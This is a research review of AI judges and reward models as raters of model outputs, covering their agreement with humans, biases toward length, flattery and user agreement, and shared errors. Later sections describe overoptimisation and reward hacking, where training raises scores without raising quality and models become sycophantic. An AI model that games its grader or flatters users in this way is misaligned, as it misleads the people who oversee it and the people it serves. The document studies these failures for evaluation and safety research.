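The ordinary correlation between AI and human ratings of single answers ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness. The human raters' inconsistency explains some of the disagreement. Their ratings of guardedness had a reliability of .43, so even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only about .66 (the square root of .43), which makes .60 very good. For deference the limit is about .45, and .14 is far below it. The AI judges also agreed poorly with each other about deference, so the trait may be unclear.

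However, averaging does not remove consistent errors. *FindLink* (2026) compared an AI judge with three human reviewers on 12 systems that assess links between scientific findings. The judge's average scores for the systems correlated .96 with the reviewers', but the reviewers gave one system, Hunyuan-7B, 3.48 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2.25. A correlation this high is also easier to reach when some systems are much better than others.

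Hisada and colleagues found the same contrast when they graded identical answers with their localised criteria and with a plain machine translation of the originals. The 18 models ranked in much the same order under both versions, but the verdict changed on 18% of the criteria that the researchers had modified, compared with 7% when the judge simply graded again. The choice of version therefore mattered more for checking whether a particular answer was right for a Japanese patient than for choosing between models.

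Training depends more on a judge's individual verdicts than a ranking does, because it rewards particular answers. Training can average out the judge's random errors over many answers, but if the judge always overrates a certain style, the model will learn that style.

### Checking against the right answer

Agreement with people can't show that an AI judge is better than people at finding the truth. Calderon and colleagues proved that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict, even when the majority is wrong. Bavaresco and colleagues also warn that people and models may agree because they share the same biases.

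Only one of the 20 data sets that Omar and colleagues used came with correct labels separate from the human ratings. It consists of small photographs that people sorted into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. A typical person was right 94% of the time. The researchers tried 45 combinations of model and prompt, and nine were at least that accurate. Eight of those nine passed the replacement test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

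This is close to the kind of comparison Meehl wanted, and people did better than most of the AI judges, although many of those were small models. People are also unusually good at recognising cats and have practised it all their lives, unlike predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. The result supports the replacement test, but it gives little evidence about whether people or models are better at judging an essay or a medical answer.

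Omar and colleagues also checked the test in simulations where they knew the right answers. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the simulated judges that were more accurate than the raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. A judge that answered at random could pass when agreement among the human raters was below .1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least .2. Several of the preference data sets they tried, including ones for generated images and speech, fell below .2.

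Questions of plain fact come close to having a known answer, because people who check them almost always agree. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, compared an automated grader with specialists on criteria that were mainly about facts, figures and structure. The specialists agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and the grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time, which the paper describes as 96.4% of the human level. But the grader disagreed with a specialist in 3.8% of comparisons, about 19 times the 0.2% rate at which specialists disagreed with each other. Since the specialists were nearly unanimous, most of the grader's disagreements on matters of fact were probably mistakes.

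In Contreras's study, raters had to judge each model's verbosity by its unrequested extras, such as disclaimers and offers of more help. The AI judges' average ratings correlated .87 with the models' word counts, against .44 for the human ratings. The AI judges would be far more accurate if verbosity meant only length, but a long answer may have few unrequested extras.

### How consistent are AI judges?

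AI judges lack the perfect consistency that gave Meehl's rules part of their advantage. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 verdicts, its answer changed on 11 of them (13%). The judge that Hisada and colleagues used changed about 7% of its verdicts when it graded again. Jev was more consistent, with verdicts that varied across five runs on about 3% of chemistry criteria. A similar model, Perplexity's Decider, gave identical verdicts when the researchers repeated their requests minutes later.

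The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared pairs of similar answers in both orders and gave the same verdict for only 65% of the pairs. Developers can have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins twice. They can also have the judge score each answer separately, as DeShong and colleagues did.

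Changes to the prompt have less predictable effects. On the emotional support task, Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt. In repeated samples of 100 items, the share of raters that Gemini 1.5 Flash beat rose from 2% to 61%, while the share that GPT-4o beat fell from 55% to 3%. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna was also sensitive to the prompt. It passed the test by Omar and colleagues on 29% of data sets when it reasoned step by step and on 53% when the researchers took a majority vote over three kinds of prompt.

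A developer can keep the prompt constant and average several runs to remove most of the random variation, but neither step makes an AI judge's scores accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small AI judges with nine people who agreed closely with one another (average pairwise correlation .97). The AI judges' scores changed little when repeated but, according to DeShong and colleagues' summary, correlated only weakly with the people's scores.

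### Training on AI feedback

The most direct way to compare human and AI feedback is to train a model on each and see which turns out better. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google did this in 2023 with summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from the model trained on human feedback to those from the starting model 73% of the time, and preferred those from the model trained on AI feedback to the starting model's 71% of the time. When people compared the two trained models directly, each won half the time.

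The team also trained models to avoid harmful answers. People rated 88% of answers as harmless from the model trained on AI feedback, 76% from the model trained on human feedback, and 64% from the starting model. Because people judged the results, the comparison should if anything have favoured the model trained on human preferences. But the tasks were short and fairly easy to judge, and an experiment with 2023 models can't show how well AI feedback would work for long reports or difficult code.

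Developers can combine human and AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic used AI feedback to make the model less harmful and human feedback to make it more helpful.

### What developers use, and what it costs

OpenAI still recommends expert comparisons for GDPval and offers the automated grader as a cheaper approximation. It uses a model to grade HealthBench answers, but doctors wrote the grading criteria.

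Models can also help write the criteria. For the Japanese version, GPT-5.5 drafted changes to the criteria, and specialists then accepted, edited or replaced them. They adopted the model's proposal for 81% of the criteria and rewrote 4% from scratch. Two other doctors later approved 94% of the results without changes. The specialists may have accepted reasonable drafts that they wouldn't have written themselves, but they could also change the points for a criterion, which the model was not allowed to do.

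At the rates Rao and Callison-Burch paid in September 2026, about 5,000 verdicts cost roughly $2 from GPT-5.6 Luna, $4 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $20 from Gemini 3.8 Flash, or between 0.04 and 0.4 cents per verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about 1.2 cents per verdict. Contreras paid each of his online raters $2.50 to rate seven answers on five traits, after two practice answers, or about 7 cents per rating.

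Expert ratings cost far more than this, as GDPval suggests, where each comparison took an hour or more. A developer who can't afford to have experts rate every answer can still afford to test the AI judge. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items, each with at least three human verdicts, were often enough to show that a judge could replace a rater.

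## What if there is no outcome to check the ratings against?

In 1917 Hughes had corn experts rate 500 ears of corn in spring, as they did each year to predict the size of the crop. Armstrong reports that the experts largely agreed with one another, and that a formula fitted to a typical expert's ratings closely matched those ratings. But the formula's scores correlated only weakly with the harvest, because the experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear.

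Hughes didn't report how accurate the experts were, so the experts may have noticed something the formula missed. Another study from the same year makes that doubtful. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, found that a seed ear's length, weight, rows and kernel size were too weakly related to yield to be useful. Only the ear's circumference had a significant relation to yield. They concluded that a judge at a corn show can't pick out high-yielding ears by looking at them.

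Without the harvest results, the corn experts' ratings would have looked very good, because the experts agreed closely and a formula reproduced their verdicts well. Researchers can calculate both of these without outcomes, but they need outcomes to calculate the validity of a model of a judge (*G* × *R*ₑ in the lens model equation). Developers who train a reward model on human ratings usually know only how far the raters agree and how well the model reproduces their ratings.

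### Mistakes that judges share

The corn formula kept a misconception that the judges shared, which is the danger Cronbach and Gleser warned about in the 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes. Such a formula can do more harm than the judges because it applies the mistake in every case. In a 1984 study that Armstrong describes, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 mental patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated .49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no relation to actual assaults (−.03). A distracted psychiatrist might sometimes overlook a patient's suspiciousness, but a model of the psychiatrists would count it every time. Armstrong makes the same point about academic reviewers, who tend to be biased against surprising findings but may let some through because they are inconsistent.

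Random and shared errors behave differently in ratings of AI outputs. Suppose that in nine pairs of answers out of ten, each rater has a 75% chance of picking the better answer. In the remaining pairs, the shorter answer is right, but each rater has a 75% chance of picking the longer, wrong one. The developer buys several labels for each pair and uses the majority choice.

| Labels per pair | Right on ordinary pairs | Right when the longer answer is wrong | Right overall |
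|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 90% |

Extra labels raise the overall figure towards 90% but no higher. On pairs where the wrong answer is long, extra labels make the result worse, because they cancel out the random mistakes that led some raters to the right answer. A reward model that pools labels from many similar pairs has the same problem, so with more data it only learns the error more precisely.

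The usual test of a reward model wouldn't reveal the problem either. Developers check how often the model agrees with ratings they kept out of training. In this example, a reward model that had learned the raters' error would agree with 75% of those ratings. One that always gave the right answer the higher score would agree with only 70%.

### Length, flattery and agreement

Real raters lean towards longer answers, but only slightly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test in which an AI annotator's only rule was to prefer the longer answer. It matched 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, and 57.7% in another collection, PRISM. A coin toss would have matched 50%. Some of the difference may not be bias, since a longer answer is sometimes more complete.

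Separating style from quality requires pairs of answers that differ only in style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while changing everything else as little as possible. For each of these five features, three people compared the two versions of 100 answers. The researchers then gave the same pairs to four reward models and three AI judges.

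The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, where they did worst. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated −.12 with people's choices and +.36 with a reward model's. People slightly disliked the padded and vague versions, while the reward model tended to score them higher.

The reward models may have learned this from ratings that were mostly reasonable. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from their training data, raters picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, a writer who organises an answer into a list may also have thought harder about it. The labels record only which answer won, so a reward model can easily learn to reward the list instead of the thought, and end up with a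 bias that its raters don't have.

Flattery showed a different pattern. People and reward models both picked the flattering version about half the time, while the AI judges picked it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced the human raters with one of these judges would have added a bias towards flattery. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the human figure comes from only 100 pairs.

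More recent reward models still show a related bias towards answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found that all five significantly favoured such answers, although the four newer ones did so much less than the older one. The paper separates agreement with a user who is right from agreement with a user who is wrong, since only the latter is a clear fault. It also found the bias hard to remove with simple edits to the network, because inside the network it was mixed up with the signal for a good answer.

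There are fewer measurements of confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists confident tone, flattery and agreement among the features most closely tied to length, so correcting for length alone may leave confident tone in place or even strengthen it.

Telling an AI judge to avoid a bias isn't always enough. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma model compare answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They then fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each rubric item, and the weight on sycophancy was positive.

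The researchers could find and fix the problem because this reward model had a visible weight for sycophancy. When they penalised sycophancy instead, the models they trained became less sensitive to users' stated opinions. They also suggest setting the sign of each weight in advance, which is the only constraint Dawes put on his random formulas. Hughes's formula was also useful because its weights were visible, and the corn experts could see from it that they cared too much about length.

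Most reward models have billions of parameters and no such list of weights. Researchers have to find their biases by experiment, and they find only the ones they think to test. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on extra pairs in which the padded or flattering version was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people chose such versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models did about as well as before on a standard test.

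### AI judges that agree with each other

Results from Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that agreement among several AI judges can mislead a developer who has no outcomes to check them against. The table compares four judges, three language models and a faster model called Jev, on seven sets of human ratings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

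| What they rated | AI judges with each other | AI judges with human labels | One rater with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | .38 | .18 | .50 |
| Single turns in a dialogue | .57 | .39 | .36 |
| Whole dialogues | .61 | .35 | .29 |
| Chatbot replies | .66 | .31 | not given |
| Long answers to questions | .70 | .46 | .39 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | .65 | .53 | .46 |
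| Replies in chats with a persona | .61 | .50 | .52 |

On all seven sets, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Shared errors among the judges would produce this pattern, but so would noisy labels. On four of the six sets where the comparison is possible, the AI judges matched the labels better than a single rater matched the other raters, so much of the disagreement there could come from the raters. On the essays, though, the raters agreed fairly well with one another, and the AI judges shared a view that differed from theirs.

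The judges' most confident mistakes are better evidence of shared errors. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident mistakes and 86.5% of those made by Perplexity's Decider, another model of the same type. If the errors were independent, we would expect them to repeat about 48% of Decider's. Using more expensive models or longer reasoning made little difference. However, of Jev's 72 confident mistakes on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so some may be matters of opinion.

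In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the errors shared by three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on pairs with reference answers. On 400 pairs, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated .56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much a panel like this is worth. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as this number of independent judges:

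effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

For three judges with a correlation of .56, this comes to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, here about 1.8. Even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones, because each new judge mostly repeats what the others have said.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority vote matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On items where all nine models agreed, their answer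 differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't help much. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, errors correlated .42 between leading models from different companies and .40 between models from Google alone. Adding judges of a different quality made the panel more independent but not always more accurate. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the small models made different errors. But they also erred far more often, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

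People share errors too, though less. Kohli estimates that ten people rating the same items would give between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

Treating correlated votes as separate evidence can change the result of an evaluation. Ten judges who each compare two systems on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the evaluation still covers only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of such comparisons, one system looked significantly better when they counted every vote separately, but not when they counted each pair once.

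### What a small set of trusted labels can do

A few labels from people who have checked carefully can expose an error that all the judges share, which adding more judges of the same kind can't do. These labels are particularly useful for ranking models, because even an accurate judge can put models in the wrong order.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain how this happens. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and on five more, so it matches the judge on 95 and scores 95%. Model B is right on the same 80 and on 15 more, so it matches the judge on 85 and scores 85%. The better model gets the lower score because the judge marks down correct answers that differ from its own.

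High agreement with experts doesn't rule this out. If a judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time, its average score for a model can be up to 15 points too high or too low. Two models could then be almost 30 points apart and still be ranked in the wrong order. Real judges' errors are rarely this lopsided, but leading models often differ by only a few points, so smaller errors can also reverse their order.

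The remedy is a method called prediction-powered inference. An AI judge scores a large number of cases, experts label a small random sample of them, and the sample shows how far off the judge is on average. In the form given by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*:

corrected average = judge's average on the unlabelled cases − judge's average error on the labelled cases

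Suppose a developer wants to know how often experts would prefer a new model's answers to an old model's. An AI judge picks the new model in 62% of 10,000 pairs. Experts label another 400 pairs, chosen at random, and pick the new model in 53% of them, while the judge picks it in 61%. The judge's figure is eight points too high on this sample, so the corrected figure is 62 − 8 = 54%. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, as long as the experts' labels are right and the sample is random. Chen and colleagues found it more precise than an older method from medical testing, which uses the judge's false positive and false negative rates.

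The gain in precision is often modest. If the judge and the experts agree on 80% of the pairs, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The 400 expert labels by themselves would have given 4.9. A refined version of the method relies on the judge only as far as its verdicts follow the experts':

corrected average = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled cases − judge's average on the labelled cases)

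Setting λ = 1 gives the simple method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. The best value here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 53.6% with a margin of 3.9 points. Without the judge, the developer would have needed about 610 expert labels for the same precision. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this number the effective sample size and treats it as the natural measure of how much the judge helped.

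Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method of this type can do much better. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with the true scores, AI verdicts can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), no matter how many verdicts the developer collects. In the example, the correlation is about .60, so the 400 expert labels combined with AI verdicts can be worth at most about 630 expert labels alone.

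They also showed that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, so the expert labels can count for at most twice their number. Suppose the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes 12 mistakes in grading them. Even if the judge catches all ten wrong answers, it also marks 12 right ones as wrong, so 12 of the 22 failures it reports aren't real. The expert labels can then count for at most about 1.65 times their number.

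In their experiments with 2024 models, the limit nearly always stayed below two, except when a strong judge graded a much weaker model. Earlier studies of the method had rarely raised the effective sample size by more than 50%. Larger gains are possible if judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model could in principle make the labels as informative as up to ten times as many. The same limits apply to cheap human raters whose majority doesn't reliably match the experts.

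Most versions of the method assume that the developer chooses what to label without looking at earlier votes. But websites that rank chatbots may choose the next pair of models based on the votes so far, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings built this way.

Training depends on individual verdicts, and correcting the average doesn't fix those. In the example, the developer learns that the judge rates the new model eight points too high, but not which of the model's wins were undeserved.

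Trusted labels have so far done less to improve the verdicts of a panel of judges. Kohli used the correct answers to give more weight to the more accurate judges, but this closed almost none of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human labels to choose between a plain majority vote and methods that discount shared errors. On eight collections of factual questions, their procedure chose the majority vote every time.

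The trusted labels also have to be free of the bias they are meant to correct. If the 400 labels come from people who favour longer answers, the judge's corrected average will have the same bias.

### What a rating stands for

Which labels to trust depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. That may be a fact someone could check, a later benefit, or the rater's own preference.

| A rating of | Example | What could check it |
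|---|---|---|
| A checkable fact | Does the court case in this answer exist? | A search of court records |
| A later benefit | Will this explanation help a pupil learn fractions? | A test next month |
| The rater's own preference | Which of these two poems do you like better? | The same rater, after a second reading |

When raters judge a matter of fact, their ratings are a cheap substitute for checking it. If two raters disagree about whether a court case exists, one of them is wrong, and a majority of raters can be wrong too. A developer can get labels it trusts by paying somebody to look up the answer, and can then see whether a model that disagrees with the raters is right.

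The corn experts were rating a later benefit, and more care wouldn't have helped them much because the information wasn't visible on the ear. The only real check was to wait for the harvest. Developers could check an explanation of fractions by testing pupils a month later, but this is slow, and the results also depend on the pupils' teachers and homework. Ratings given on the spot can also favor harmful answers. Someone with a poor business plan may enjoy hearing that it is excellent, rate the answer highly and then lose their savings.

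When raters report a preference, their judgment partly defines what the model should predict, so they can't be wrong about it in the way they can be wrong about an outcome. If a reader prefers the first of two poems and a model picks the second, the model's choice doesn't reveal something about the poems that she missed.

It does so only partly, because people can misreport their own preferences. She may have been tired, clicked the wrong button, or liked the first poem only because she read it first. A model fitted to many of her choices could predict what she would say after a second reading better than her one hurried click does, which is the usual benefit of bootstrapping. But if she has read both poems again and still prefers the first, the model is wrong.

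A preference for long answers is therefore a bias if the developer wants ratings to measure correctness, because it can lead raters to pick a longer answer that is wrong. But if the developer wants to know what people enjoy reading, and they enjoy long answers, the score should reflect length.

A single comparison often mixes all three. Someone comparing two answers about back pain may consider whether the anatomy is right, whether the exercises will help and which answer has the kinder tone, but the label records only which answer they preferred. A developer who asked about each separately would at least know which ratings an expert could correct.

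### Should developers average people's preferences?

People can disagree without anyone being mistaken, even on questions that sound factual. One such question is whether "some of the guests left early" implies that others stayed. A logician would say no, since "some" doesn't rule out "all", but many people would take it that way in conversation. Kohli's 1,000 items require this kind of judgment, and at least 80 of the 100 people gave the same answer on only 179 of them. He had deliberately included many contested items, from a collection that researchers use to study disagreement. He cites earlier research showing that such disagreement is systematic, not just noise, and notes that the majority label on a contested item may be only the most popular reading.

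A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons turns these differences into one score. The main argument for this is that a model must still answer when it has no information about the user. If 60% of people prefer a short reply and 40% a long one, always giving the short reply suits 60% of them. Giving short replies 60% of the time and long ones 40% of the time would suit only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Averaging also counts each rater's vote equally and stops one person's odd tastes from deciding how a product used by millions behaves.

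But the 40% who want a long reply never get one. This matters little if everyone is sometimes in the minority, but it is unfair if the same people are in the minority on question after question. The raters whose preferences are averaged may also differ from the model's users, in which case most users may not share the preference of most raters.

Simple votes also don't measure how much people care. Suppose 60 people find a joke mildly amusing and 40 find it deeply insulting. If they vote between an answer with the joke and the same answer without it, the version with the joke wins, although the 60 would barely miss it.

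Sometimes there is no consistent group preference to learn. Imagine three equally large groups of users and three styles of answer:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Chatty |
| 2 | Detailed | Chatty | Brief |
| 3 | Chatty | Brief | Detailed |

Two thirds of users prefer brief to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to chatty, and two thirds prefer chatty to brief. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, because brief would have to score higher than detailed, detailed higher than chatty, and chatty higher than brief. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when all three styles have the same score. The reward model would then score the styles as if users were indifferent between them, even though every user has a clear favourite.

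Averaging is easiest to defend when one answer has to serve everybody and people's preferences differ only slightly, as with the default length of a reply. It is harder to defend when the model could find out what a particular user wants, since a user who wants a short answer can ask for one.

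## What happens when a model is trained to score well?

A language model trained against a reward model or an AI judge usually improves at first. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better, and sometimes the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Nothing in Meehl's studies resembles it. The formulas Goldberg applied had no effect on his patients' test results, whereas training keeps changing a model to raise its score.

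### Answers that change to suit the judge

Suppose a judge scores 99 in 100 answers correctly on an ordinary test and badly overrates the other one. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. If each round doubles the odds of the overrated kind, ten rounds raise those odds from 1:99 to about 10:1. The judge is then wrong on about 91% of the answers it scores, even though it hasn't changed. Populations also drift in Recht's examples, but there the prediction rule doesn't cause the drift.

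This can happen without any intention to cheat. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates it with a very simple simulated model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common during training when it was associated with high quality, and rarer when it was associated with low quality. The Price equation, which biologists use to predict how a trait spreads under selection, tracked these changes closely. If no action on the list had the trait, training couldn't produce it.

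A good average can therefore hide the errors that matter most. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained with a reward model that watches video. It found that a standard evaluation hid the reward model's errors on the cases that training made more common.

### Picking the best of 16

The simplest way to push a score up involves no training. A developer generates *n* answers to the same request, has the judge score them, and keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-*n* sampling. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, it can compete with reinforcement learning, though it takes more computing each time somebody asks a question. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

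The gain is easy to work out if everything follows a normal curve. Measure quality in standard deviations from the average answer, and let the judge's score be the quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation between score and quality is then:

1 / √(1 + 0.75²) = .80

A table from the University of Washington gives the average size of the largest of *n* normal draws. For 16 draws it is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The answer with the best score is therefore 1.77 standard deviations above average in score, and its expected quality is:

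.80 × 1.77 = 1.41

The chosen answer is about 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical one, which is a large improvement. Its score is 2.2 higher in the same units, and the extra 0.8 is error, because picking the highest score selects for errors that raise the score as well as for good answers.

When the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, this reduces the developer's gain but never reverses it. Choosing from more answers always helps, though each additional answer helps less.

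### Judges that look good and choose badly

A perfect judge would have gained 1.77 in this example, so the imperfect judge achieved 80% of the possible gain, which matches its correlation of 0.8. The relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same request, but developers often report a different one.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena. Across all the answers, its scores correlated .47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each request captured only 21% of the possible gain. That answer was the best of the four 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

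Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between requests. Some requests get poor answers from every model, and a judge that scores all of those answers low will have a decent overall correlation even if it can't tell apart the four answers to a single request. Within requests, the correlation was only .27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of the pairs it had to separate.

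Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 requests:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a request | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .87 | .70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .59 | .42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .56 | .47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .47 | .27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .31 | .23 | 19% |

The last two columns nearly match, as the normal-curve calculation predicts. Stronger judges now exist and may do better, but a developer would still have to check the middle column. Including obviously bad answers in the test makes a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added some, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from .47 to .82, although it was no better at choosing between the similar answers.

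Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better, instead of having it score each separately, raised the captured share from 21% to 61% on a set of matched pairs. The improvement didn't carry over reliably to choices among four answers, where a full round of comparisons did worse than separate scores under a fixed budget. Landesberg tested only one-off choices by a fixed judge and didn't measure the effect on training. The weakness should matter there too, because training also depends on differences between answers to the same request.

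### Rare, very large errors

Large errors are extremely rare under a normal curve. Fewer than 1% of the draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. Large errors are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions, where the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*.

To see why this matters, take the judge from the earlier example and add one fault. It completely misreads one answer in 1,000 and gives it a random score between 7 and 10, higher than almost any accurate reading would produce. The overall correlation between score and quality barely moves, from .80 to .78. Here is the expected quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above average:

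| Answers to choose from | Normal errors only | One answer in 1,000 misread |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.08 | 0.00 |

With 16 answers, there is a 98% chance that none is misread, so the fault does almost no harm. With 10,000, several are almost certainly misread, and one of those gets the highest score. That score is unrelated to the answer's quality, so the developer might as well have picked an answer at random.

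*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, demanding ever higher scores eventually yields answers no better than average. Demanding higher scores keeps raising quality without limit if the errors have a light enough tail and quality is unbounded.

A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into the paper, objected that "catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up where one started. Others doubted that a judge's errors are ever independent of quality, since a judge that is reliable on familiar answers may fail on strange ones. The proof for light tails does depend on independence. The discussion includes a counterexample in which the judge is perfect on exceptional answers but noisy on ordinary ones, where its errors have a standard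 deviation of 2. An ordinary answer needs an error of about 4.5 standard deviations to score 10, whereas an answer that deserves a 10 must be ten standard deviations above average in quality, which is far rarer. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to ordinary answers, even though this judge makes fewer errors than one that is equally noisy everywhere.

Kwa and his co-authors also looked at the scores of two open reward models, which appeared to have light tails. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models' errors also have light tails. Failure on unfamiliar answers may therefore be a bigger danger with real reward models than rare extreme scores.

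### How the true score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of overoptimisation. Having people judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers were really improving.

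They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point using KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same text. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to about 1.8 for 16 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing *d* for its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)
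- Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they erode. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The small reward model's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

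Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were hardly better than chance. Making the language model five times larger barely changed the amount of overoptimisation.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because they only shrink the gain. Gao and colleagues thought the main cause was that optimisation produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, so what the model had learned no longer applied. They also noted that their study left out any gap between what raters approve and what they want, because it treated the gold model's verdicts as right by definition.

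### What later studies changed

The same problem occurs when developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

The fall in quality isn't inevitable, though. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the basic design with newer models of one to two billion parameters. They used two larger reward models as the standard of quality and checked them against AI judges from another family, which agreed on about 86% of pairs. They calculated how much of the rise in score had no quality behind it:

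unsupported share = 1 − (gain in quality / gain in score)

By the end of training this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the models. In one run it grew from 7% after 50 training steps to 39% after 600. Quality levelled off and never fell more than a tenth of a standard deviation below its peak. The researchers attribute this to a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Gao's team had left that penalty out of most of its runs.

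An average can stay steady even when training does serious damage. Two of the reward models were each 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons. Before training against either, one language model answered 35% of a set of factual questions correctly. Training against the first reward model lowered its score to 30%. Training against the second instead lowered it to 2%, because the language model almost stopped answering such questions. A developer comparing the two reward models by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either.

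### Models that follow the grader

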